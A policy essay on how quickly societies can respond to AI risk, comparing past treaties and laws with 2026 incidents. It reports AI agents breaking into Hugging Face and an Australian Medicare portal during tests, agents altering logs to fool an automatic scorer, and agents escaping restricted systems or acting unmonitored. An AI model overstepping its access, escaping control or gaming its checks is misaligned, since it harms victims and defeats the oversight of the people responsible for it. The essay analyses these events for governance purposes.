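To make **biological weapons**, an attacker has to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and learn practical skills that are hard to pick up from instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to stop attacks at these steps, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Such measures work whether or not AI helped the attacker. But a state weapons programme, or a trained scientist with a laboratory, has already overcome many of the obstacles, and AI could supply the missing knowledge. A single release of a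 contagious pathogen could also cause a catastrophe, so the danger could come before many people are able to make one.

**Loss of control**, in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes and people cannot stop them, could begin inside a single company. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI agents that do research for their developer could falsify safety experiments or use the company's chips for unauthorised projects. They could do this before the company sold the system to anyone. This challenges the idea that risks arrive only with deployment, unless deployment includes a company's own use and testing. OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

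Narayanan and Kapoor reply that developers can keep AI under control through outside limits on what it can do, even if its goals are wrong, and they do not expect this to be especially hard. Slow adoption also limits the damage, since an AI system has less to seize if it does not already run power stations and armies. Slow adoption might therefore make a loss of control less severe without delaying it.

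**Gradual loss of human influence** is the danger that fits their argument best. Companies, courts and ministries might hand over decisions one by one because AI is cheaper or better, until people no longer have the knowledge or power to take them back. Because this requires wide and deep adoption, no single system or user could bring it about. Such adoption is still some way off. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), only 18% of the AI-using small businesses in a Goldman Sachs training programme had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

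But a slow danger may give no clear warning. Each step could seem sensible to the people taking it, and they might not notice when the process became irreversible. Average adoption figures could also hide the danger. If a few large banks, armies and government departments gave up control to AI, that would matter much more than whether the typical small firm used it.

### The adaptation buffer

Society can prepare for a dangerous AI capability before it becomes common. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in frontier models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do and can build defences. Much of this work need not involve AI. Governments could help power companies improve their security,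 stockpile protective equipment and pay for antiviral drugs that work against many viruses.

Toner thinks the buffer will eventually run out because copying a given capability keeps getting cheaper, even as the best models get more expensive to build. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed by about two-thirds a year, a model that takes $100 million of computation to train today would take about $33 million after one year and less than $4 million after three, even if chips did not get cheaper. Faster AI research would presumably make this cost fall faster, so an acceleration could bring a dangerous capability sooner and also shorten the time between its first appearance and its spread.

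Most attackers would use an open-weight model instead of training their own. Anyone can download and run such a model because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produced. The developer cannot take the model back, and users can remove its safeguards. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that open-weight models were "only months behind" the most capable closed ones.

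This is a rough estimate, and the lag may differ between capabilities. An open model that matches last spring's best model at coding may be worse at biology. The lag also depends on the attacker's equipment. Toner says that something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. An organisation with a good server could therefore get the capability well before a person with only a laptop.

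A few months is very little time to improve the security of every hospital. Clymer and colleagues call it "adaptation lag" when safety and governance measures fall behind rapidly changing capabilities. They argue that society's protection depends on how long governments have after learning of a catastrophic capability before it spreads to malicious or careless people. They also say that AI companies need more than two years to prepare most of the necessary safety practices.

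If a defence takes 24 months to build and open models are four months behind the frontier, work has to start 20 months before the capability first appears. Toner would lengthen the buffer through short delays before developers publish powerful models, and through better forecasts of particular capabilities so that work can begin earlier. In April 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so. Anyone who took that warning seriously has had more than a year and a half to prepare.

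Narayanan and Kapoor also want society to become more resilient, and they oppose strict limits on releasing AI because these could gain only a few months. That could be valuable if a defence is nearly ready. If the defence is still two years away, having only a few months is a reason to worry about their approach too. They acknowledge that the US government has done little of the preparation they recommend.

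### When the buffer fails

A thief who copies a frontier model's weights does not have to wait for an open model to catch up. Clymer and colleagues warn that attackers could use a stolen system to build better ones without a skilled research team. An AI system might also copy itself out of the company and keep improving elsewhere, and it might not become extremely dangerous until months or years later. Protecting the weights from the most capable attackers would probably take years and require far stronger security than leading companies had in 2025.

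Secrecy can shorten the buffer even without theft. If a company has a dangerous capability in January, tells nobody until May, and a rival publishes an equally capable model in July, outsiders get two months to prepare instead of six. When Clymer and colleagues wrote, the American and British government institutes that test AI examined models only before public release and could not track models that companies used internally. Legal duties to report problems may not fix this. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important limits in the European rules and warns that companies may report too little.

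The buffer could also disappear after a model has spread. Toner worries that somebody will find a technique that suddenly makes already-downloaded models much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no time to prepare before those abilities spread beyond the frontier, and nobody could recall the models.

Toner thinks frontier AI will help defenders to some extent while attackers are still using older models. But an attacker needs to find only one organisation that has not installed the new protection. Defenders may also face several new threats at once. If these came within a few years, together with economic and political turmoil and the possible loss of control of superintelligent AI, Toner writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". She is even less confident that adaptation would work against AI takeover, because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools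 but none with machines more capable than themselves.

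## How long do laws and treaties take?

Governments usually need years to pass a law or agree on a treaty, but some of their best-known responses to danger took only months. A response has five stages: somebody gives a warning, governments recognise the problem by formally taking it up, they agree on a text, the text enters into force (becomes binding), and somebody starts to enforce it.

The table gives the dates of these stages for seven responses. No single event served as the warning for the European Union's AI Act or New York's RAISE Act, so their times start at the first formal proposal.

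| Response | Warning | Recognition | Agreement | In force or in use | Enforcement | Time to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | June 1974 | March 1977 | September 1987 | January 1989 | July 1989 | 14½ years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1945 | January 1946 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 1972 | 24½ years |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | March 1954 | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | October 1963 | 9½ years |
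| Moscow–Washington hotline | October 1962 | December 1962 | June 1963 | August 1963 | None needed | 10 months |
| China's generative AI rules | November 2022 | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | August 2023 | 8½ months |
| EU AI Act | – | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024 | August 2026 for general-purpose models | 3 years 3 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | – | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 | 22 months |

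### Ozone and nuclear weapons

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but manufacturers disputed the science, and nobody had yet observed the damage. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol 28 months later. At first it required them only to halve CFC production, but they soon strengthened it. Rich countries had stopped nearly all production by 1996.

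This slow response still succeeded because the damage was reversible. A UN-backed assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. So the world had more than 14½ years to respond, though nobody could have been sure of that in 1974.

Governments recognised the danger of nuclear weapons almost at once. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission on the control of atomic energy. The United States then proposed putting the technology under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had followed the United States in testing a bomb.

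The treaty came too late to stop those four, but it may have stopped others. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Alliances and the cost of a weapons programme probably also kept the number down. A late treaty could still help because nuclear weapons spread one country at a time, but it would have been useless against a technology that could destroy civilisation the first time anyone used it.

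### What made the fast cases fast?

During the Cuban missile crisis, the US government took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments signed an agreement on a direct line eight months later, and it was working by the end of August 1963. Only two parties had to agree, the equipment was cheap, and neither side had to give up a weapon.

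The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed nine years of public pressure and five years of negotiation. The pressure began in 1954, when fallout from the Castle Bravo test made the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating about a test ban in 1958. Their negotiators finished the text in ten days in July 1963, and the treaty entered into force less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

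The negotiators also left out the hardest question, underground tests, because banning them seemed to require inspectors on Soviet territory, which Moscow resisted. The treaty banned tests everywhere else, where countries could detect most explosions from a distance. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground.

China's rules on generative AI took effect less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists them among the Chinese measures for labelling AI-generated content and assessing its safety. Government agencies issued the rules without needing a parliamentary debate. The rules mainly cover what chatbots may tell the public, which is much easier to regulate than whether companies build more powerful AI.

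A few famous cases are a poor guide to how quickly governments usually respond, because people remember the treaties that succeeded and many failed efforts never produced one. Countries began signing a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, and 30 years later it still has not entered into force. A list of completed responses omits such cases, so it makes governments look faster than they are.

The measured time also depends on the starting date. The test ban took less than a year from the Cuban missile crisis but nine and a half years from Castle Bravo. The ozone treaty took 14½ years from the first warning and less than four from the discovery of the Antarctic hole. In both cases, earlier work made the fast final stage possible. A government that started from nothing after a frightening event would probably take longer.

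### Why is law slower than technology?

The legal scholar Gary Marchant discussed the "pacing problem" in the 2011 book *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. He argued that many laws are written as if technology will stand still, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adapt. If he is right that these institutions have slowed, their responses may be taking longer even as AI shortens the time available to respond.

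Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised them.

Some rules apply only to models whose training used more than a certain amount of computation. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since legislators chose that number, developers have learned to improve models by letting them compute for longer when they answer a question. The threshold doesn't count that computation, so a law like this can become less effective even though everyone obeys it.

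In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is expensive.

Even a parliament that could pass a law in a day still wouldn't know what to write. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call the "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

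Collingridge's answer was to keep technologies flexible, introduce them gradually and make mistakes easy to correct. This is good advice for most technologies, including most uses of AI, but it works only if people survive their mistakes and can still undo them.

### Five years from proposal to enforcement

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it was concerned with uses such as facial recognition. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later. Legislators were still negotiating the Act, and they added rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The EU gave its final approval in May 2024. The duties on developers of these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

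The whole process took more than five years, including more than two after the final vote. Legislators chose that delay to give companies and regulators time to prepare, and could have chosen a shorter one. Meanwhile, the best models' time horizon at a 50% success rate grew roughly 1,400-fold between the original ChatGPT and February 2026. Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, said that when Parliament adopted the law, "we couldn't even conceive of what AI is now able to do", according to The Indian Express' *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*.

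Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has also postponed the law's duties on high-risk AI systems until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. These duties cover uses such as hiring and education, so the delay matters less for existential risk than it may seem. The EU did not postpone separate rules that require developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address large-scale dangers, including biological weapons and loss of control.

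The EU passed these postponements in only about eight months, because the original duties were to begin in August 2026 and many companies were not ready. The same amendments ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, less than a year after such images caused a scandal on the social network X. So the EU can legislate quickly when a deadline is close, the harm is obvious and a suitable bill is already under discussion.

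The Commission used its new powers within a month of getting them. It sent its first formal requests for information to AI developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. It can also restrict access to a model and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

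*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents, including how many there were and what the companies had changed since. These questions are still an early step in enforcement. The Commission's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to The Indian Express, and the members of a scientific panel that the law created to advise on frontier models were appointed only in June.

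The law also generally exempts research and testing that a company does before it releases a model in Europe. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so it is unclear whether the Commission can penalise the company for the attack. The exemption leaves a gap, because loss of control could begin inside a company long before it releases a model.

### A new Congress with an old president

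In April 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, read Anthropic's warning that its Mythos model was too dangerous for the public. During votes that day, she shared her alarm with Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI, and they quickly drafted a bill to require safety tests. Five months later, Congress still had no vote planned. The Indian Express reports that some members wanted to wait until after the November elections, and others did not want to restrict an industry that President Trump wanted to keep free of regulation. Companies also lobbied hard, and members argued over details.

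The elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act, her bill with Obernolte, to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not yet accepted the changes.

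Even with these majorities, Democrats cannot pass a strong law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto anything that passes. As Wiblin points out, Congress needs 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him. If every Democrat voted for a bill Trump opposed, it would still need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. Otherwise its supporters would have to wait until he leaves office in January 2029, 33 months after Anthropic's warning.

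Congress has quicker tools than an ordinary law. Wiblin suggests questioning company staff under oath and attaching AI measures to bills that a president can hardly veto, such as the annual defence bill. According to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, leading House Democrats have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies do not have to comply, but from January these Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas.

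Wiblin doubts that such measures will be enough. He thinks Congress will pass much stronger rules only after an incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face, and he wants experts to draft good laws before that happens. The history of the test ban supports this advice, since the negotiators of 1963 could draw on five years of earlier work. But it also shows that politicians in a hurry may adopt the easy part of a proposal and leave out the rest.

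American states can act without waiting for Congress, but their laws also take time. New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for developers of frontier AI, takes effect in January 2027, 22 months after legislators introduced it. Illinois will not require audits until 2028. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, which would be before the Illinois requirement begins.

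### Quick agreements with little in them

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls and hire outside auditors, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The signatories could move quickly because the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

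Four days earlier, the United States and China had announced regular talks on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments said the next talks would take place by the end of November, in nearly identical statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The leaders' summit that week ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

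The planned US-China channel for AI incidents resembles the 1963 hotline, but it will be harder to make useful. In 1963 each government controlled its own missiles and would normally know if it had launched one, whereas a dangerous AI incident could happen inside a private company without the government knowing. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make big AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones were serious enough to tell each other about. So even if two presidents can announce the channel in a day, it may depend on domestic rules that take years.

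The two countries may not go much further soon. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, said at a panel discussion reported by VOA that the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the current relationship allows. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that Trump later said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI.

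The United Nations has not been much quicker. The secretary-general appointed an advisory body on AI in October 2023, and 22 months later the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a forum for governments to discuss AI, neither of which can make binding rules.

### In defence of slow laws

Slow legislation can produce better rules. The EU's AI Act was proposed in 2021, and legislators were still negotiating it when ChatGPT appeared, so they could add rules designed for ChatGPT and similar systems. If the Act had passed within a year, it would have had no such rules. Delay also lets opponents find mistakes and makes it harder for a government to use a frightening event to take powers it would never give back.

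Bengio and colleagues point out that international agreements also have drawbacks. They limit what each country can decide for itself and leave less room to try different approaches. Without a worldwide agreement, the EU, New York and Illinois can each try their own rules, and others can copy whatever works. This is similar to what Collingridge recommended, but people need enough time to compare the results, and Illinois's experience with audits will be of little use to anyone who has to write a law in 2027.

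Governments can also respond without passing a new law. AI companies already have to obey criminal law and contracts, and their victims can sue them. In *AI After The Midterms* (2026), the law firm Jones Walker lists American measures that did not need Congress, including a Justice Department task force on AI and conditions in the government's contracts with AI suppliers. In Europe, an earlier law on digital services let the Commission open an investigation into X in January 2026, soon after the scandal over sexual images from X's chatbot, Grok.

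Agencies can change rules quickly too. Lau and colleagues describe the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company suspected of helping China obtain restricted AI chips. On 29 October 2026, *The New York Times* reported on the company's links to Chinese intelligence. Within 18 days the US Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting such chips through foreign data centres, and a week later it restricted sales to Megaspeed. But Commerce Department agents had already spent months investigating the company before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025.

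Response time depends greatly on whether somebody already has the power to act. If somebody does, a response may take only weeks, so the years the EU spent on the AI Act could save time in a later emergency. But the slow work of making laws has to happen before the warning, when few people see a need for it.

Existing powers have weaknesses, however. Courts mostly deal with harm that has already happened, and no company could pay compensation for a catastrophe that killed most of humanity. Bengio and colleagues add that it can be hard to trace harm to a particular design decision, or to decide whether the developer, the user or a business in between is responsible. Measures that a president introduces alone are also easy to reverse. President Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later.

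Officials must also recognise that they need to use their powers. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, China grounded the model the next day, the EU the day after that, and the United States on 13 March. Regulators already had these powers when another 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, but they let the planes keep flying.

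## How quickly were the AI incidents of 2026 noticed and answered?

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers while their developers were training or testing them. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and almost eight weeks to discover that another agent had got into an Australian government website. These incidents can be used to measure some response times.

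The table counts days from the start of each incident. For Hugging Face, it counts from the start of the most intense phase.

| Incident | Developer finds out | Developer tells those affected | Public finds out | Corrective step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July (day 9) | About 21 July (day 10) | 16 July from Hugging Face (day 5), 21 July from OpenAI (day 10) | Hugging Face stops the attack two days after detecting it; OpenAI announces tighter controls on 21 July (day 10) |
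| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 19 June | By 12 August (day 54) | 10 September (day 83) | 24 September (day 97) | Government takes the portal offline on 15 September (day 88) |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations, from April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July (three to four months) | Company reports on 31 August that it suspended some tests and training |
| Google's test breach, May | Unknown | Unknown | September (three to five months) | Unknown |
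| OpenAI research model gets limited internet access, 20 September | Apparently the same day | Unknown | By 25 September (day 5) | OpenAI pauses training the same day |

Five incidents are too few to give a reliable average, and most of the dates come from the companies. The table also leaves out any incident that nobody has found. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company was checking tests from as far back as November 2025. If it found a breach from that month in October 2026, the breach would have gone unnoticed for about eleven months, so the delays in the table are probably shorter than the typical delay.

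### The victim noticed first

OpenAI had given its agents a set of cybersecurity problems, some so hard that they might have had no solution. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected it largely with its own AI and ended it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. On 16 July, Hugging Face told the public that an AI agent had broken in. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

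The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were the attackers, and it said so publicly on 21 July. Although OpenAI had records of its agents' actions, it did not identify them as the attackers until four days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

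The agents worked much faster than the people. METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI safety, examined the attack at OpenAI's request. They found that after one agent discovered how to get files from Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using the same method within hours. About 700 agents eventually took part.

OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and the activity that led up to the attack had begun in May. OpenAI also says in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe, though it reached this conclusion after it knew what to look for. It had left those safeguards off to measure how well the models could hack. If OpenAI is right, the nine-day delay came from its decision about how to run the test, and it could have avoided much of the delay with tools it already had.

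Hugging Face published its first notice before it had finished investigating and later corrected its statement of how long the attack had lasted, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The corrections are a reason to treat all early dates with some caution, but they also suggest that a company can warn people quickly and fix the details afterwards. OpenAI was slower to explain itself. In late July it promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune (2026), and it published the report on 26 August, 36 days after admitting responsibility.

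### Eighty-eight days in Australia

The Medicare case is the only one in which outsiders can follow almost every stage, because the Australian government released nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from them. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in California), and the portal stayed online for another 88 days.

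| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| OpenAI discovers and records the breach | At most 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | At least 29 days |
| The agency reads the email | 1½ days |
| The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 4 days |

Discovery was the slowest stage, and it might have taken much longer. OpenAI found the breach only because the attack on Hugging Face had led it to search its old records. In the same search, it found that its agents had accessed the systems of three other Australian public bodies, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

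Kwon said OpenAI had waited to tell the agency because it wanted to understand the facts first. He now thinks it is better to notify people even with incomplete information. OpenAI eventually sent its message to an address meant for tips from the public, where it sat for a day and a half.

Services Australia then moved fairly quickly, even with a weekend in between. But the news spread slowly inside the government. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, which had been open for less than a year, both heard nine days after the email arrived. Before the institute heard that day, a member of a minister's staff texted Services Australia's security chief to ask whether anyone had told it, and he replied that nobody had.

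Officials also contributed to the delay in telling the public. The security chief wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the government's consent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, two weeks after the email.

If OpenAI had written to the agency on 12 August and the agency had reacted at the same speed, the portal would have gone offline about four weeks earlier. A law requiring companies to report incidents could prevent that delay, but it could not by itself shorten the 54 days before OpenAI knew, since a company cannot report something it hasn't noticed. To detect incidents sooner, companies have to watch their agents more closely or let somebody else watch them.

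### What did the companies stop?

When it admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) said it was putting strict controls on its infrastructure even though they would slow its research. A week later it said it had also shut down the research prototype involved. Heath's (2026) *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* reports that on 18 August the company announced it had paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety. That was 29 days after it had traced the attack. The pause lasted two weeks, though OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

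OpenAI reacted much faster in September, when it paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause must have begun on 20 September, the day of the incident. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

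Anthropic also stopped work, saying in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. It disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. It is not clear when Anthropic discovered the first three, so the dates don't show whether it was slow to notice them or slow to announce them.

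During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted systems. They sometimes succeeded, and the company fixed the weaknesses they had used. The agents also helped uncover a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without realising it was dangerous, but had not released a new version, so ordinary users went months without the correction.

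On 22 October METR and Redwood Research announced that an earlier review of OpenAI's systems had found several more weaknesses. One of them could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this. By 22 October OpenAI had been training its most advanced models again for three weeks.

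### Were governments slower?

Australia's parliament questioned OpenAI on 6 October, 12 days after Albanese made the breach public. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had ordered in September. It also promised an AI safety regulator that could punish companies for failing to report incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

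But none of this yet obliges a company to do anything. The recommendation on reporting is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026), and it has no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027, so any new duty will begin at least six months after the breach. Until then, OpenAI and Anthropic can decide for themselves whether to tell Australians about a breach, as both acknowledged (CNA, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). Australian police have not opened a criminal investigation because nobody has formally reported a crime.

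The government has also kept the review's findings secret, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The secrecy may protect the agencies, but it makes it harder for other countries to learn from what went wrong.

In September, about seven weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into it. At the end of that month, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that this investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so its timing is little help in judging how fast the agency reacts to an incident. In late November, the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents.

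Companies changed their own practices faster than governments changed the rules, and they didn't need a vote to stop a training run. But in the Medicare case, OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 days before telling the agency, which took the portal offline less than six days after the email arrived. The risk of lawsuits and angry customers gives a company a reason to delay announcing a mistake, even if it fixes the problem quickly.

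OpenAI has tried to speed up its disclosures. By 18 September it had promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they needed a little more investigation. In October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search its records for other incidents. OpenAI can afford this more easily than most organisations, which suggests that it could have begun looking much earlier.

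### Survivable warnings or late discoveries?

These incidents can be read as the kind of mistake people learn from. The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with the company's public models and datasets, OpenAI found no sign that its agent had seen anyone's medical records, and Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to uncover the Medicare breach, strengthen its monitoring and pause its training. Between July and September, the time OpenAI took to notice a problem fell from nine days to apparently less than one. Ord worries that very rapid AI progress would take away the chance to learn from moderately powerful systems, but in 2026 people still had that chance and made some use of it.

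OpenAI had no usable warning of the Medicare breach until its agent had already entered and left the portal. If the harm had been irreversible, even an immediate response to that warning would have been too late. The agent entered the portal almost three weeks before the main attack on Hugging Face began. If OpenAI had noticed at the time, it could have tightened its tests before July and might have prevented that attack.

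People who favour the first reading can reply that OpenAI was hardly looking for incidents in June and now looks constantly. The September incident supports this reply, but it is a single case, and the account of how it happened comes from OpenAI. The company also says that its agents found no route to the internet they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but routes that are harder to exploit may exist.

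The agents that attacked Hugging Face altered records of their own actions so that an automatic scoring program would count their solutions as honest. OpenAI took nine days to find them, even though they were not mainly trying to deceive its security staff. An agent that set out to hide from its developer would probably be harder to catch.

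## Can AI make collective responses faster?

The main reply to the argument that accelerating AI leaves too little time to respond is that AI can also speed up the response. AI systems already do safety research, forecast events and search computer records for intrusions, and they may soon help draft laws and negotiate treaties. If they sped up every part of a response as much as they sped up technology, people would be no more likely to respond too late than they are now. But some parts, such as elections, may not speed up at all.

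### How much of the response has to speed up?

Suppose, as before, that technology moves *s* times faster. A share *p* of the response speeds up equally, and the rest takes as long as ever. The response time then falls from *R* to

*R* · (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

In the earlier example, a tenfold acceleration shrinks a ten-year window to one year, and the response takes six years without AI's help. If AI makes half of the response ten times faster, the other half still takes three years, so the total is 3.3 years. To finish within one year, AI would have to speed up about 93% of the response by the same factor.

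The same condition has a simpler form. If *F* is the part of the response time that AI cannot shorten, the response succeeds when

*F* ≤ (*W* − *R*)/(*s* − 1)

The top of the fraction is the original slack, four years in this example.

| Speed of technology | Response window | Share of the response that must speed up | Longest part that can stay slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 years | 33% | 4 years |
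| 5 times | 2 years | 83% | 1 year |
| 10 times | 1 year | 93% | 5 months |
| 100 times | 5 weeks | 99.3% | 15 days |

These numbers are only an illustration. The formula assumes that each step begins only when the previous one ends, though officials could start drafting rules while scientists are still testing. It leaves out the possibility that AI will give an earlier warning, which would lengthen the window. It also doesn't measure whether the faster response is any good.

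In the Medicare breach, for example, the portal stayed online for 88 days, and OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to discover the breach. If AI monitoring had found it in one day and everyone had then acted as quickly as they did, the portal would have stayed online for about 35 days. Better monitoring could hardly have shortened this further, because OpenAI spent most of those 35 days deciding when to tell the agency. AI might have sped up that decision too, since the company says it was trying to establish the facts.

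### Automated safety research

The best evidence of a faster response comes from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on one well-defined problem, training a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it.

A larger Anthropic study followed in August. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small, publicly available models.

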